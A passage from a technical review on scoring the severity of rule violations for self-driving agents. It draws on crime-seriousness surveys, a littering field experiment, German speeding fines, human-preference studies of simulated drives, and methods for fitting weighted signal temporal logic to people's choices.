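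|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shove, and theft of \$10 | 1.5 and 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Shove, and theft of \$1,000 | 1.5 and 6.9 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Injury needing hospital, and theft of \$10 | 12.0 and 1.7 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 14.6 |
| Injury needing hospital, and theft of \$1,000 | 12.0 and 6.9 | 12.0 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| Kidnapping, and \$1,000 ransom | 21.2 and 6.9 | 21.2 | 28.1 | 24.5 |

People always judged the violation more severely when there was a second offence, which the minimum doesn't capture. The sum is closer to people's judgements in the first four rows, and the two rules are about equally close in the last. In the first row, people's judgements were much more severe than the sum predicts, perhaps because taking \$10 by force is a robbery, which is more frightening than a shove and a theft on separate occasions.

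Adding the scores of the parts gives too high a total when both parts are serious. The Bureau of Justice Statistics fitted curves to these scores and estimated that a kidnapping with a loss of \$10,000 would score 25.6, while adding the parts gives 32.9. It still considered addition good enough for most practical purposes. In police records from Philadelphia, 99% of the offences that combined injury and theft involved less than \$1,000, and the errors are small for such amounts.

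Gottfredson (1981), in *Describing Probation Populations*, calls the assumption of additivity untenable, based on experiments in which extra money added less to the seriousness of a robbery than to that of a theft, and nothing if the victim died. Gottfredson's own system scores an offence on up to six dimensions, such as bodily harm, property loss and fraud, and never combines them into a total. If two acts fall under the same dimension, only the more serious one counts. This rule resembles the rulebook by Xiao and colleagues, which compares the worst violation within each class of norms. However, Gottfredson adopted it as a coding convention, so it is not evidence that people ignore the lesser act.

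The bombings provide some evidence that people come close to counting only one harm when the harms are of the same kind. People scored twenty deaths at 72.1, which is much closer to the 43.9 for one death than to the 878 that adding up all twenty would give. But a single bomb is one act, and none of these comparisons covers an offender who repeats or prolongs an offence, so they don't show whether people think five seconds at 53 km/h are worse than one.

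### The same outcome, different blame

Roth's prosecutors also rated nine crimes in which one person died. The scores ranged from 39.2 for reckless driving to 104.2 for a death during a rape, so the outcome alone did not decide them. A fatal stabbing got 85.7, and knowingly selling bad cooking oil got 58.1. The lowest scores went to reckless driving and water pollution, the crimes in which the offender was least likely to have expected a death.

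Li, Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Which Matters More*, measured blame directly. They gave 623 people in China six short stories in which someone did or did not mean harm, and harm did or did not follow. The participants rated how bad the intention was, how bad the outcome was and how much blame the person deserved. Both ratings predicted blame, but intention did so much more strongly, with a standardised coefficient of 0.70 against 0.26 for outcome. (A coefficient of 0.70 means that when the intention rating rises by one standard deviation, blame rises by 0.70 standard deviations.)

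The gap between the coefficients depends partly on the stories. The researchers dropped two of the original eight because readers did not find the bad intention in them bad enough, which made the remaining contrast in intention stronger. People who imagined themselves as the victim gave more weight to the outcome. People judging on someone else's behalf gave less weight to intention when the outcome was severe.

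Robustness depends only on measured behaviour, so a deliberate breach and a careless one score the same if the behaviour is the same. That may be acceptable for measuring danger, but not for measuring blame.

People also fill in what a description leaves out. When Gottfredson's respondents rated offences with no stated loss, they had, judging by their scores, imagined about \$150 for a simple theft and \$50 for a street robbery, close to the real averages. Someone who hears that a driver was 20 km/h over the limit may likewise imagine a typical street and typical traffic, so the rating depends on those assumptions as well as the speed.

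### When the amount does not count

For some norms, people deny that the amount matters. In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca described protected values, which people refuse to trade off against other things, especially money. For example, someone may believe that no profit can justify driving a species to extinction. Baron and Spranca found that people with such a value tend to be insensitive to quantity, judging it just as wrong to cause a small amount of the forbidden harm as a large amount.

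For a norm of this kind, the violation score should be zero if the agent kept the norm and a constant if it did not. A person who calls two acts equally wrong could still think one is more serious. The number of deaths clearly affected the seriousness scores above, although many people would say that killing even one person is absolutely wrong.

### Litter on a station platform

All of this evidence comes from what people say, but Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, observed how people behave. In May 2015, at the two largest railway stations in Cologne, a female actor walked up to a passenger who was standing alone and dropped litter where the passenger could see it. For the small violation she dropped an empty coffee cup, and for the large one she dropped a big paper bag of rubbish that included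 the same kind of cup. A colleague a few metres away recorded whether the passenger told the actor to pick it up or expressed disapproval, either of which counted as direct punishment.

In half of the trials, 10 to 15 seconds later, the actor dropped some books as if by accident. This gave the passenger a way to punish her indirectly, by not helping. The experiment covered 404 passengers, and each saw only one version.

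| | Cup | Bag |
|---|---|---|
| Direct punishment, no books dropped | 18.63% | 21.00% |
| Direct punishment, books dropped | 11.00% | 7.84% |
| Direct punishment, all trials | 14.85% | 14.36% |
| Helped with the books | 13.00% | 11.76% |

None of the differences between cup and bag is statistically significant. The 59 passengers who objected were also about equally harsh in both cases, as rated by two assistants who did not know the study's purpose.

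Passengers did see a difference between the two acts. In one survey at the same stations, 510 people rated how much one of the two violations would bother them, from 0 to 3. The average was 1.96 for the cup and 2.19 for the bag. In a second survey, 324 people compared the two directly. On the whole, they judged the bag more severe and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand.

Balafoutas and colleagues explain the two kinds of punishment separately. Confronting someone is risky, and the risk seems greater with a worse offender. Among survey respondents who would be bothered but would not intervene, 53.7% cited fear of retaliation when the litter was a cup and 67% when it was a bag. Fear does not explain the refusals to help, since nobody mentioned it in that context. A small violation seems to have been enough for people to refuse help, because 90.3% of those who would withhold it from at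 least one of the two litterers would withhold it from both.

The helping rates are also the clearest sign that people's reactions change abruptly between compliance and violation. In an earlier study at the same place, 42.9% of passengers helped an actor who had not littered. The rate was 13% after the actor littered a cup and 12% after the actor littered a bag, so even the smaller violation produced nearly all of the decline.

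The result contrasts sharply with laboratory experiments in which people can pay to reduce the earnings of someone who contributes too little to a common fund. In two experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, participants spent 2.25 to 3 times as much punishing large shortfalls as small ones. Yet the large shortfalls annoyed them only about 15% more, similar to the 12% difference between bag and cup. In most such experiments, a unit of punishment costs no more for a large violation than for a small one, and the offender usually cannot retaliate.

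Balafoutas and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect as large as the one in the laboratory. They can confidently rule out an effect of that size, but not a small one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in direct punishment is from about 7 percentage points lower for the bag to 6 points higher. If punishment rose in line with annoyance, by 12%, the rate would go from about 15% to 17%, and the experiment could not have detected it. The experiment also compared only two sizes, so it cannot show the shape of the relationship between size and punishment. For a designer, its main lesson is that people's punishment of a violation in everyday life is a poor guide to how bad they think it is.

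### Repair and official penalties

Even without fear of retaliation, punishment depends on what other options people have. In an online game in *Why we don't always punish* (Heffner and FeldmanHall, 2019), another player proposed to keep between 60 and 90 cents of a dollar, and the participant could then change both players' payouts. On average, participants left the other player with about 50 cents, however unfair the offer. They therefore took away about 10 cents after the mildest offer and 40 cents after the worst, so the amount they took rose linearly with the excess over an equal split. But this looks more like undoing the unfairness than like retribution. In another version, participants who could get full compensation for themselves mostly chose not to punish.

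Rossi, Simpson and Miller (1985), in *Beyond Crime Seriousness*, asked residents of the Boston area to judge sentences for 50 typical crimes. They found no one-to-one relationship between how serious a crime seemed and what punishment seemed fitting.

Germany's schedule of fines, as revised in November 2021, sets the following amounts for car drivers who speed in built-up areas.

| Excess speed (km/h) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
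|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine (euros) | 30 | 70 | 180 | 260 | 400 | 560 | 700 |
| Euros per km/h | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

Here, by contrast, the fine grows faster than the excess speed. Seven times the excess brings 23 times the fine, an exponent of about 1.6. From 31 km/h over the limit, the driver normally also loses their licence for at least a month. The schedule treats following distance similarly. At speeds between 80 and 130 km/h, the fine is 75 euros if the gap in metres is less than a quarter of the speed in km/h, and it rises in steps to 320 euros if the gap is less than a twentieth.

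Legislators set fines partly to deter dangerous driving, so a schedule of fines doesn't directly measure public opinion. It still shows that the curve for theft may not apply to traffic, where each extra km/h can do more harm than the last because the energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed. A later section covers people's judgements of driving itself.

### Credit for doing more than the norm asks

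Robustness is also higher for a driver who stays further below the limit. In Jay Jackson's return potential model, which social psychologists have used since the 1960s to describe norms, approval can instead peak and then fall. The model plots a group's approval or disapproval of a behaviour against its amount. For speaking in a meeting, approval might rise at first, peak at a moderate amount and then turn into disapproval. The peak marks the ideal amount, and the group tolerates any amount for which the curve is above zero.

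On a road with a 50 km/h limit, the approval curve might peak at 45 km/h and fall on both sides, so people would disapprove of a driver at 20 km/h even though the robustness is 30. Adding a minimum speed to the STL formula can imitate this, but slow driving then counts as a violation even if no law forbids it. The model only provides a way to draw the curve, and its shape for any particular norm has to come from asking people.

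The experiments by Li, Xiao and Sun bear on this only indirectly. In stories about helping, praise depended more on the outcome than on the intention, the reverse of what they found for blame. This suggests that people give credit for extra good done to others. A driver who leaves a cyclist 3 m instead of 1.5 m may earn some credit, whereas one who drives at 20 km/h on an empty road benefits nobody. The difference between praise and blame is also a reason to doubt that one signed number, on a continuous scale from very good to very bad, can represent both.

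### What the shape does to an agent

If extra compliance earns no credit, we can write the competing shapes as one violation score. For an excess of $m$ over the limit,

$$
v(m) =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } m \le 0,\\
c + k\,m^{p} & \text{if } m > 0.
\end{cases}
$$

The constant $c$ is the jump at the threshold, $k$ sets how much size matters, and $p$ sets the curvature. The negative part of robustness for a speed limit has $c = 0$ and $p = 1$. Seriousness ratings for theft suggest $p$ between 0.14 and 0.29, and the German fines suggest $p$ of about 1.6. Protected values, and the refusals to help in Cologne, seem to fit a large $c$ and a $k$ close to zero.

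As long as $k$ and $p$ are positive, the choice does not affect which of two breaches of the same norm is worse, because the score always rises with $m$. It matters a lot when an agent adds up or averages its scores. Suppose an agent can either drive 3 km/h over the limit on ten trips or drive 30 km/h over on one trip and comply on the other nine. With a linear score and no jump, the two are equally bad. With $p = 0.27$, the ten small breaches are about five times as bad as the single large one, so the agent would learn to do all its speeding on one very fast trip. A jump at the line also favors one large breach over many small ones. With $p = 1.6$, the single fast trip is about four times as bad, so the agent would speed slightly on many trips instead. A designer who copied the curve from seriousness ratings could therefore get an agent that commits fewer but much more dangerous violations.

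## Do violation scores predict which driving people find reasonable?

Driving allows a more direct test than the studies of theft and littering, which did not use scores computed from a signal. Researchers can score a drive and ask people to judge the same drive.

### The Reasonable Crowd

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested this for Motional, a self-driving car company, in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They created 576 simulated drives in 92 traffic scenarios. Drives in the same scenario differed only in the car's own trajectory. On a crowdworking website, 65 annotators watched videos of two drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. They made 40,560 choices about 1,682 pairs, or roughly 24 per pair.

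The researchers scored each drive on 14 rules covering collisions, distance to pedestrians and vehicles, yielding, speed, and staying on the road, on the correct side and in the lane. The average drive broke four rules and only about 4% broke none, so most choices were between two drives that each broke at least one rule.

They then tried to predict people's choices from these scores. One method was a rulebook that experts wrote without seeing the data. It compares violation scores only if both drives have the same most important broken rule. The other methods were statistical models trained on the annotations. Logistic regression adds up the 14 score differences using fitted weights, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers tested these models on scenarios not used for training.

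To label one drive in each pair as better, they used the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each drive a strength $s$, chosen so that the probability of someone preferring drive $i$ to drive $j$ is as close as possible to

$$\frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked, mostly because it doesn't rank distance to vehicles on the left above or below distance to vehicles on the right. It matched the labels on 78.9% of the other pairs. On all pairs, logistic regression matched 79.1% of the labels and the random forest matched 82.3%. Guessing would match 50%, and the median annotator agreed with the labels 84.1% of the time.

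These results show that the 14 scores capture much of what people respond to, but they are weaker evidence about whether the size of a violation matters. If one drive hits a pedestrian and the other only strays out of its lane, the rulebook can rank them by which rules each one broke, so yes/no verdicts would produce the same ranking. The overall accuracy doesn't separate such pairs from pairs where the size of a violation decided the ranking.

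The statistical models did use size, but only as the difference between two scores. An excess of 10 km/h compared with 0 therefore had the same effect as an excess of 40 compared with 30, so the models could not capture whether the first few km/h over a limit count for more or less than later ones.

### When people disagree

Annotators split almost evenly on some pairs, so even a method that always matched the majority would often disagree with individual annotators on those pairs. The table groups the pairs by the share of annotators who chose the more popular drive. The rulebook's figures include results from a small decision tree that ranks the pairs the rulebook leaves open.

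| Share choosing the more popular drive | Pairs | Rulebook | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% | 54.3% | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.3% | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 70.6% | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 86.8% | 90.4% | 93.3% |

The first column also shows how often a randomly chosen annotator agrees with the majority. The random forest does about as well as an individual annotator in every row. The rulebook does too on the divisive pairs, but it does worse on the clear ones. It gets about 100 of the 763 clearest pairs wrong, and disagreement among people cannot explain most of those errors. The random forest gets about 50 wrong using the same 14 scores, so some of the rulebook's errors come from how it combines them.

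The labels in the first row are also less reliable. If people are evenly split, 24 votes can easily come out 14 to 10 by chance, so some of the apparent errors in that row may be due to wrong labels.

Helou and colleagues also found that their models were more confident about pairs on which people agreed, with a correlation of 0.66 for logistic regression and 0.73 for the random forest. Logistic regression bases its confidence entirely on the weighted difference in violation scores, so larger differences tended to go with broader agreement. This is the study's closest evidence on how much worse people find one option than the other, but people can agree widely even when the difference is small. For example, everyone might say that passing a cyclist with 1.4 m of room is worse than passing with 1.5 m, but only slightly worse.

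### Scores taken from STL formulas

The scores in the Reasonable Crowd were not all robustness degrees. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested scores closer to STL on the same annotations. They wrote most of their 19 rules as STL formulas and gave each rule a violation score, but several of these scores still differ from plain robustness.

| Norm | Violation score | Relation to robustness |
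|---|---|---|
| Distance to vehicles and pedestrians | Largest shortfall at any moment | The negative part of robustness |
| Speed limit | Square of the largest excess | Same ranking, different size |
| Staying on the drivable surface | Largest value of the car's area outside plus its squared distance from the surface | Worst moment, with an adjusted margin |
| Correct side of the road | Area on the wrong side, added up over time | Every moment counts |
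| Staying in lane | Number of time steps outside the lane | Duration only |
| Collisions | Kinetic energy the car loses, plus the change in the other party's | A measure of harm |

The adjustment for the drivable surface adds the car's distance beyond the road's edge to the area of the car that is off the road, so the score keeps rising after the whole car has left the road. With area alone, a car one metre beyond the edge would score the same as a car fifty metres beyond it.

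Chang and colleagues ranked groups of rules, with safety-critical rules first and rules about staying on the correct part of the road second. They left out progress and passenger comfort, which they could not test with the data. Without tuning, their rulebook matched people's preferences 80.9% of the time. Adjusting thresholds, such as the required distance to another car, raised this to 81.8%. Both figures are slightly above the 78.4% for the earlier rulebook with its decision tree, but results varied by about two to three percentage points between test runs.

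The untuned result is good evidence that scores like these can be useful without being fitted to people's judgements. We cannot infer from it how seriousness grows with the margin, because rescaling a rule's score never changes a rulebook's ranking. An exponent of 0.27, as in the theft ratings, or of 1.6, as in the German fines, would give the same accuracy.

Accuracy rose to about 86% when the researchers chose a separate order of priorities for each scenario. They interpret this as evidence that people's priorities depend on context. That is plausible, but the figure probably overstates how well such a rulebook would predict new choices. With safety-critical rules fixed at the top, the other four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and scenarios average only about 18 pairs each. The researchers describe no separate test pairs for this step. Picking the best of 24 orders for so few pairs would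 raise accuracy somewhat even if context made no difference.

### The worst moment or the total?

Chang and colleagues also tested one of the main objections to robustness, that it depends on a single moment. For the three rules about distance to other vehicles, they replaced the largest shortfall with the sum of all shortfalls. This changed only 6 preferences, and accuracy fell from 80.97% to 80.92%.

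A designer could reasonably conclude that the choice between the two scores hardly matters for these rules in these scenarios. The scores can rank two drives differently only if one car comes very close for a short time, the other stays slightly too close for longer, and no higher-priority rule has already settled the ranking. People's choices can favour one score only where the two disagree, and six disagreements are too few to show that people judge a drive by its worst moment. The test also leaves out speeding, where a long mild breach and a short severe one are easy to imagine.

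In this dataset, changing what the rules measured had a larger effect than changing whether the scores took a maximum or a sum. The original rules use the car's future path to decide whether another vehicle counts as in front, on the left or on the right. Using the direction the car is pointing instead changed 23 preferences and raised accuracy to 81.63%. Checking whether the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road changed 69 preferences and lowered accuracy to 78.95%.

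### Where the scores went wrong

In one pair from the Reasonable Crowd, one car came much too close to a vehicle on its right, while the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook gives higher priority to staying on the correct side, so it ranked the second car lower, but all 14 annotators preferred that car. Size clearly mattered in comparing violations of two different norms, which a strict priority order does not allow. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small enough breaches of the more important rule.

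Counting the size of every violation can also go wrong. In another pair, one car hit a vehicle and the other hit a pedestrian, and 29 of 34 annotators considered the collision with the vehicle more reasonable. The rulebook gave the same ranking because it puts pedestrians first. Logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the car that hit the pedestrian as more reasonable. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, which may explain some of the dissenting votes.

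Other errors came from the threshold. One rule required the car to keep its distance from pedestrians who were off the road, for example on the pavement. In one pair, one car changed lanes to keep the required distance and the other stayed in its lane. All 14 annotators preferred the car that stayed in its lane, and Helou and colleagues concluded that the required distance may be too large. In that case, the violation score was positive where people saw nothing wrong, and changing the curve above the threshold would not have fixed the error.

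The rule for distance to pedestrians on the road had the opposite problem. The required distance already increased with the car's speed, but apparently not by enough. In one pair, 33 of 34 annotators preferred the car with the larger violation, which was moving much more slowly.

Xiao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Reasonable Crowd, give a formula for a rule of this type. At each moment, the violation score for one pedestrian is

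$$\left(\frac{\max(0,\; d_1 + \eta v - d)}{d_1 + \eta v_{\max}}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the pedestrian, $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{\max}$ is its top speed, and $d_1$ and $\eta$ set the required distance. Suppose $d_1$ is 1 m. Car A passes a pedestrian at a distance of 0.5 m and a speed of 2 m/s, and car B passes at 1.6 m and 12 m/s. The table shows how $\eta$ decides which of them is worse.

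| | Shortfall of car A | Shortfall of car B | Worse car |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta = 0.1$ s | 0.7 m | 0.6 m | A |
| $\eta = 0.2$ s | 0.9 m | 1.8 m | B |

STL computes the shortfall correctly in both rows. The annotations help in choosing between them, and that choice determines what a metre of shortfall means at different speeds.

The square in this formula makes no difference with one pedestrian, but with two it can change which car scores worse. Xiao and colleagues square the violation at each pedestrian's worst moment, average the squares and take the square root. Suppose car C passes one pedestrian 1 m too closely and gives the other enough room, while car D passes both 0.6 m too closely. Before division by the common denominator, C scores 0.71 and D scores 0.6, so C is worse. A plain average would give 0.5 and 0.6, making D worse.

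### Who closed the gap?

In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. Chang and colleagues' standard rulebook favoured sudden evasive manoeuvres, such as a lane change, because these kept more distance. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that the pedestrians were responsible for being too close. They suggest that scores should distinguish the breaches a car causes from those that others cause.

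This agrees with the evidence that blame depends on more than the outcome. But the annotators did not give reasons, and they may have just disliked the abrupt manoeuvre. A lane change is also harder for everyone nearby to predict, and predictability ranked above distance in the priority order that best fitted this scenario.

A rule can take some account of responsibility without measuring intention. The German safe-distance formula does this by giving a driver three seconds to recover after another vehicle cuts in. For pedestrians, a designer could count only the shortfall that would have occurred if they had stood still. If the rule requires a 2 m gap and a pedestrian steps 1.5 m towards a car, leaving 1 m, the ordinary shortfall is 1 m. Had the pedestrian not moved, the gap would have been 2.5 m, so the score would be zero. This version could describe blame, but it would be dangerous to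 use for braking decisions because a car that ignored people walking towards it would also score zero.

### Ordinary rules in unusual situations

Newer studies have looked for situations where rule-based scores and people's judgments disagree. They use the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), a common measure for self-driving software. The EPDMS multiplies penalties for serious failures, such as collisions, by a weighted average of scores for progress, lane keeping, comfort and time to collision. The lane-keeping score is 0 if the car stays more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, and 1 otherwise.

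*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared real drivers' trajectories with artificial alternatives. One of the researchers chose the preferred trajectory in each pair and discarded pairs that seemed too ambiguous, so the results represent one expert's view. In 663 test pairs, one trajectory kept to its lane and the other left it but made more progress. The researcher preferred the human driver's trajectory in 91.7% of these pairs. Some of the preferred human trajectories left the lane, for example to get past a stopped vehicle, while others stayed in it and made less progress, so lane keeping was a poor guide to which trajectory was preferred. In another 503 pairs that differed only in progress, the researcher preferred the human trajectory 60.4% of the time.

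In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether human driving that had scored low under the rules was reasonable in the circumstances. The annotators considered only 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second clips to be failures. They accepted one driver's crossing of a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck, but not another driver's spending too long in the oncoming lane. These examples suggest that both the reason for a breach and its duration matter, though two examples cannot show how much.

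On a test set of these clips, EPDMS scored a randomly chosen reasonable clip higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one about 58% of the time. It picked the preferred trajectory in 56.5% of 862 pairs from Song and colleagues' data. Both results are close to guessing, but they do not contradict the 80% in the Reasonable Crowd, because the researchers deliberately collected cases that the rules handle badly. So a score can work well across a broad set of scenarios and still fail where a good driver has a reason to break a rule.

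Sun and colleagues then trained a model to decide which rules were relevant to each scene before combining their scores. Accuracy on the same pairs rose to 82.8%. Much of the failure therefore came from applying rules in scenes where people thought those rules should be overridden.

High agreement can also come from an easy test. Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, asked 21 people to choose between two trajectories in each of seven scenarios. A ranking that put safety first, then distance to the destination and then path length matched 84.9% of their votes. But in every scenario at least one trajectory had no safety violation, so nobody had to choose between a small violation and a large one. Safety and distance to the destination also never conflicted, and ranking by distance first gave the same agreement.

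### How far real drivers deviate

How people drive is another clue to what they tolerate. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely drivers in six American cities followed two rules. The following-distance score is the actual gap divided by the distance the car would travel in three seconds. The speed score is the speed limit divided by the car's speed. A score of 1 on either measure means full compliance.

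The average score was 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. Just over half of the drivers kept the full three-second gap, and almost 80% kept at least three-quarters of it. More than 60% kept to the speed limit. Speed scores below 0.75 were rare, so few drivers exceeded the limit by more than a third. (Bogdoll and colleagues say a quarter, but a car 25% over the limit scores 0.8.) Bogdoll and colleagues left out cars travelling at less than 80% of the limit, so the share of all drivers who kept to the limit would be higher.

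If nearly half of all drivers violate a rule's threshold, a large jump in the violation score at that threshold would probably not match most people's idea of unreasonable driving. This is only an inference, because drivers may do things they would criticise in others. Bogdoll and colleagues assume that small deviations are socially accepted, but they cannot test this with their recordings. They suggest that heavier penalties may be one reason drivers follow speed limits more closely.

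Their scale also ranks violations differently from robustness. A car at 30 m/s with a gap of 45 m and a car at 10 m/s with a gap of 15 m both have half the required distance, so both score 0.5. The cars' robustness values are −45 m and −15 m, so by that measure the first violation is three times as large. Data on how often each violation occurs cannot show which scale is closer to people's judgement.

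### An experiment on the margin

All the comparisons with people's choices test the rules, thresholds, priorities and violation scores together. People also chose which drive was more reasonable, so they can prefer a driver who broke a rule to a cautious one. They might choose differently if asked which driver broke the rule more seriously.

Numerical ratings have a similar limitation. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recordings of rare situations, raters scored each alternative trajectory as a whole. Song and colleagues object that no public standard defines the difference between a 7 and an 8, and a rating of the whole trajectory doesn't show how much any one breach contributed.

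To isolate the margin, researchers would have to vary only the margin. Suppose a car must leave a cyclist 1.5 m of room. Viewers could see the same manoeuvre with 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 0.9 or 0.6 m. If they saw a much bigger difference between 1.6 and 1.4 m than between 1.8 and 1.6 m or between 1.4 and 1.2 m, that would be evidence of a jump at the threshold. Passing distance would suit this experiment better than speed, which Helou and colleagues say is hard to judge from a simulation.

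The questions would need to cover how much worse one breach is than another, as well as which is worse. For example, viewers could also say whether seriousness increases more from 1.4 to 1.2 m or from 0.8 to 0.6 m. A linear margin treats these steps as equal. If seriousness grows like the theft ratings, the first step should seem larger, and if it grows like the German fines, the second should.

To test whether duration matters, the experiment would need pairs of drives that the two scores rank differently. For example, one car could stay 1.2 m from the cyclist for ten seconds, and another could come within 0.6 m for one second. The second car is worse by its worst shortfall (0.9 m against 0.3 m), but the first is worse if the shortfalls are summed with one reading per second (3.0 against 0.9).

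Testing whether responsibility affects people's answers requires pairs of scenarios with the same gap between the car and the cyclist. In one version the car would move towards the cyclist, and in the other the cyclist would swerve towards the car. A score based only on the gap is the same for both, so any consistent difference in people's answers would come from something the score leaves out.

Such an experiment would need more answers per pair than the Reasonable Crowd collected. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 200 people to reliably distinguish a 60–40 split in opinion from an even one. With 24 people, only a much more lopsided split can be detected reliably.

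An easier first test could use the existing annotations. Researchers could select the pairs in which both drives broke the same most important rule, and check how often people preferred the drive with the smaller violation score. If the size of the difference matters, people should prefer that drive more than half the time, and more often as the gap between the scores grows. Researchers could also train the same model twice, once with the sizes of the differences and once with only which drive broke each rule more. Helou and colleagues trained only one of their models, a Bayesian network, on the second kind of input. It also differs from their other models in method, so comparing it with them would not isolate the effect of size.

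## Can the score be fitted to people's judgements?

Standard robustness has no parameters left to adjust once someone has written the formula and chosen the units, so it cannot be fitted to reflect that people care more about distance than about speed. Weighted STL adds weights that can be fitted. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) introduced it so that designers could state which parts of a formula matter most. Researchers have since tried to learn the weights from people's choices.

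### Weights on parts of a formula

Each input to a minimum or maximum gets a positive weight, and we multiply the input by its weight before comparing. In the version that later studies use, the weighted scores of "and" and "always" are

$$
\begin{aligned}
r(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\; t) &= \min\bigl(w_1\, r(\varphi_1, t),\; w_2\, r(\varphi_2, t)\bigr),\\
r(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\; t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} w_{t'-t}\; r(\varphi, t').
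\end{aligned}
$$

"Or" and "eventually" take a maximum in the same way. A designer can therefore give one norm more weight than another, prefer one way of complying (such as leaving a cyclist room instead of slowing down), or give more weight to certain moments in a time window.

Suppose drive P is 3 km/h too fast and 1 m too close to the car ahead, while drive Q is 1 km/h too fast and 2 m too close.

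| | Speed margin | Gap margin | Unweighted score | Score with weights 1 (speed) and 3 (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive P | −3 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Drive Q | −1 | −2 | −2 | −6 |

Without weights, Q is better. With a weight of 3 on the gap, P is better.

Multiplying a number by a positive weight never changes its sign, so the weighted score has the same sign as the unweighted one. Whatever the weights, a drive scores below zero if and only if it breaks the rule.

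Weights are most useful when an agent cannot keep every norm. In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues, a car must reach a target in time, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked area, but no route does all three. One route spends two time steps in the blocked area, and the other spends two outside the lane. With equal weights, the two routes tie under a weighted version of the AGM average. If the blocked area has a higher weight, leaving the lane counts as the milder breach.

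However, a plain weight above 1 makes a norm count more when it is breached but less when it is kept. Suppose a drive keeps both norms, with a speed margin of 2 and a gap margin of 1. Unweighted, the gap decides the score because its margin is smaller. A weight of 3 on the gap raises its margin to 3, so the speed decides the score instead.

Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this in their original definition. They scale the weights to add up to 1, then multiply a negative margin by its weight and a positive margin by one minus its weight. With weights of 1/4 and 3/4, the compliant drive's weighted margins are 1.5 for speed and 0.25 for the gap, so the more important norm, the gap, decides the score. P and Q score −0.75 and −1.5, the same ranking as in the table. The later studies multiply every margin by its weight, positive or negative, which affects what their fitted weights mean.

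### Learning the weights from comparisons

Few people could say whether distance deserves a weight of 2 or 3, but most can say which of two drives they prefer. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore start with a formula whose weights are unknown, which they call parametric weighted STL. Their data are pairs of drives, each with a preferred drive $s_i^+$ and a rejected drive $s_i^-$. They look for the weights $w$ that put as many pairs as possible in the right order:

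$$
\max_{w > 0}\; \sum_i \mathbf{1}\bigl[\, r_w(s_i^+) > r_w(s_i^-) \,\bigr].
$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the preferred drive gets the higher score and 0 otherwise.

Suppose, for example, that someone prefers P to Q. Let $a$ be the weight on speed and $b$ the weight on the gap. P scores $-\max(3a, b)$ and Q scores $-\max(a, 2b)$, so P scores higher exactly when $b > 1.5a$. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 3$ fits this choice, but so does $a = 1$ and $b = 100$. More comparisons narrow the range. If people contradict each other, no weights will fit every choice.

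The best weights are hard to find for a larger formula. The objective is a count, which stays flat and then jumps, so its gradient doesn't show how to change the weights. Nested operators also multiply unknown weights together. In the five-second drive, the speed margin at the third reading has one weight for the speed norm and another for the third reading, and the score depends on their product. The 2024 study therefore tested 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best. It also used the gradient of a smoothed objective, which was much slower.

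*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns the search into a problem that standard software can solve exactly, given enough time.

1. **Pruning.** They remove every part of the calculation whose sign differs from that of the whole score, because no positive weight could make it decide the result. The five-second drive scores −3, so its eight positive margins drop out. Only the speed margin of −3 at the third reading and the gap margin of −1 at the fourth remain.
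2. **Taking logarithms.** All remaining numbers now have the same sign, so it is possible to take the logarithm of their sizes. Let $u_3$ and $u_4$ be the weights on the two readings, and $w_s$ and $w_g$ the weights on speed and gap. The size of the score is then
$$
\ln |r| = \max\bigl(\ln u_3 + \ln w_s + \ln 3,\;\; \ln u_4 + \ln w_g + \ln 1\bigr).
$$
The margins are known, so the only unknowns are the logarithms of the weights, which appear in sums instead of products. A logarithm also never changes which of two positive numbers is larger, so the best weights stay the same.
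3. **Solving.** Yes/no variables record which term decides each maximum or minimum and whether each pair is in the right order. All other constraints are linear. This is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### How well do fitted weights predict choices?

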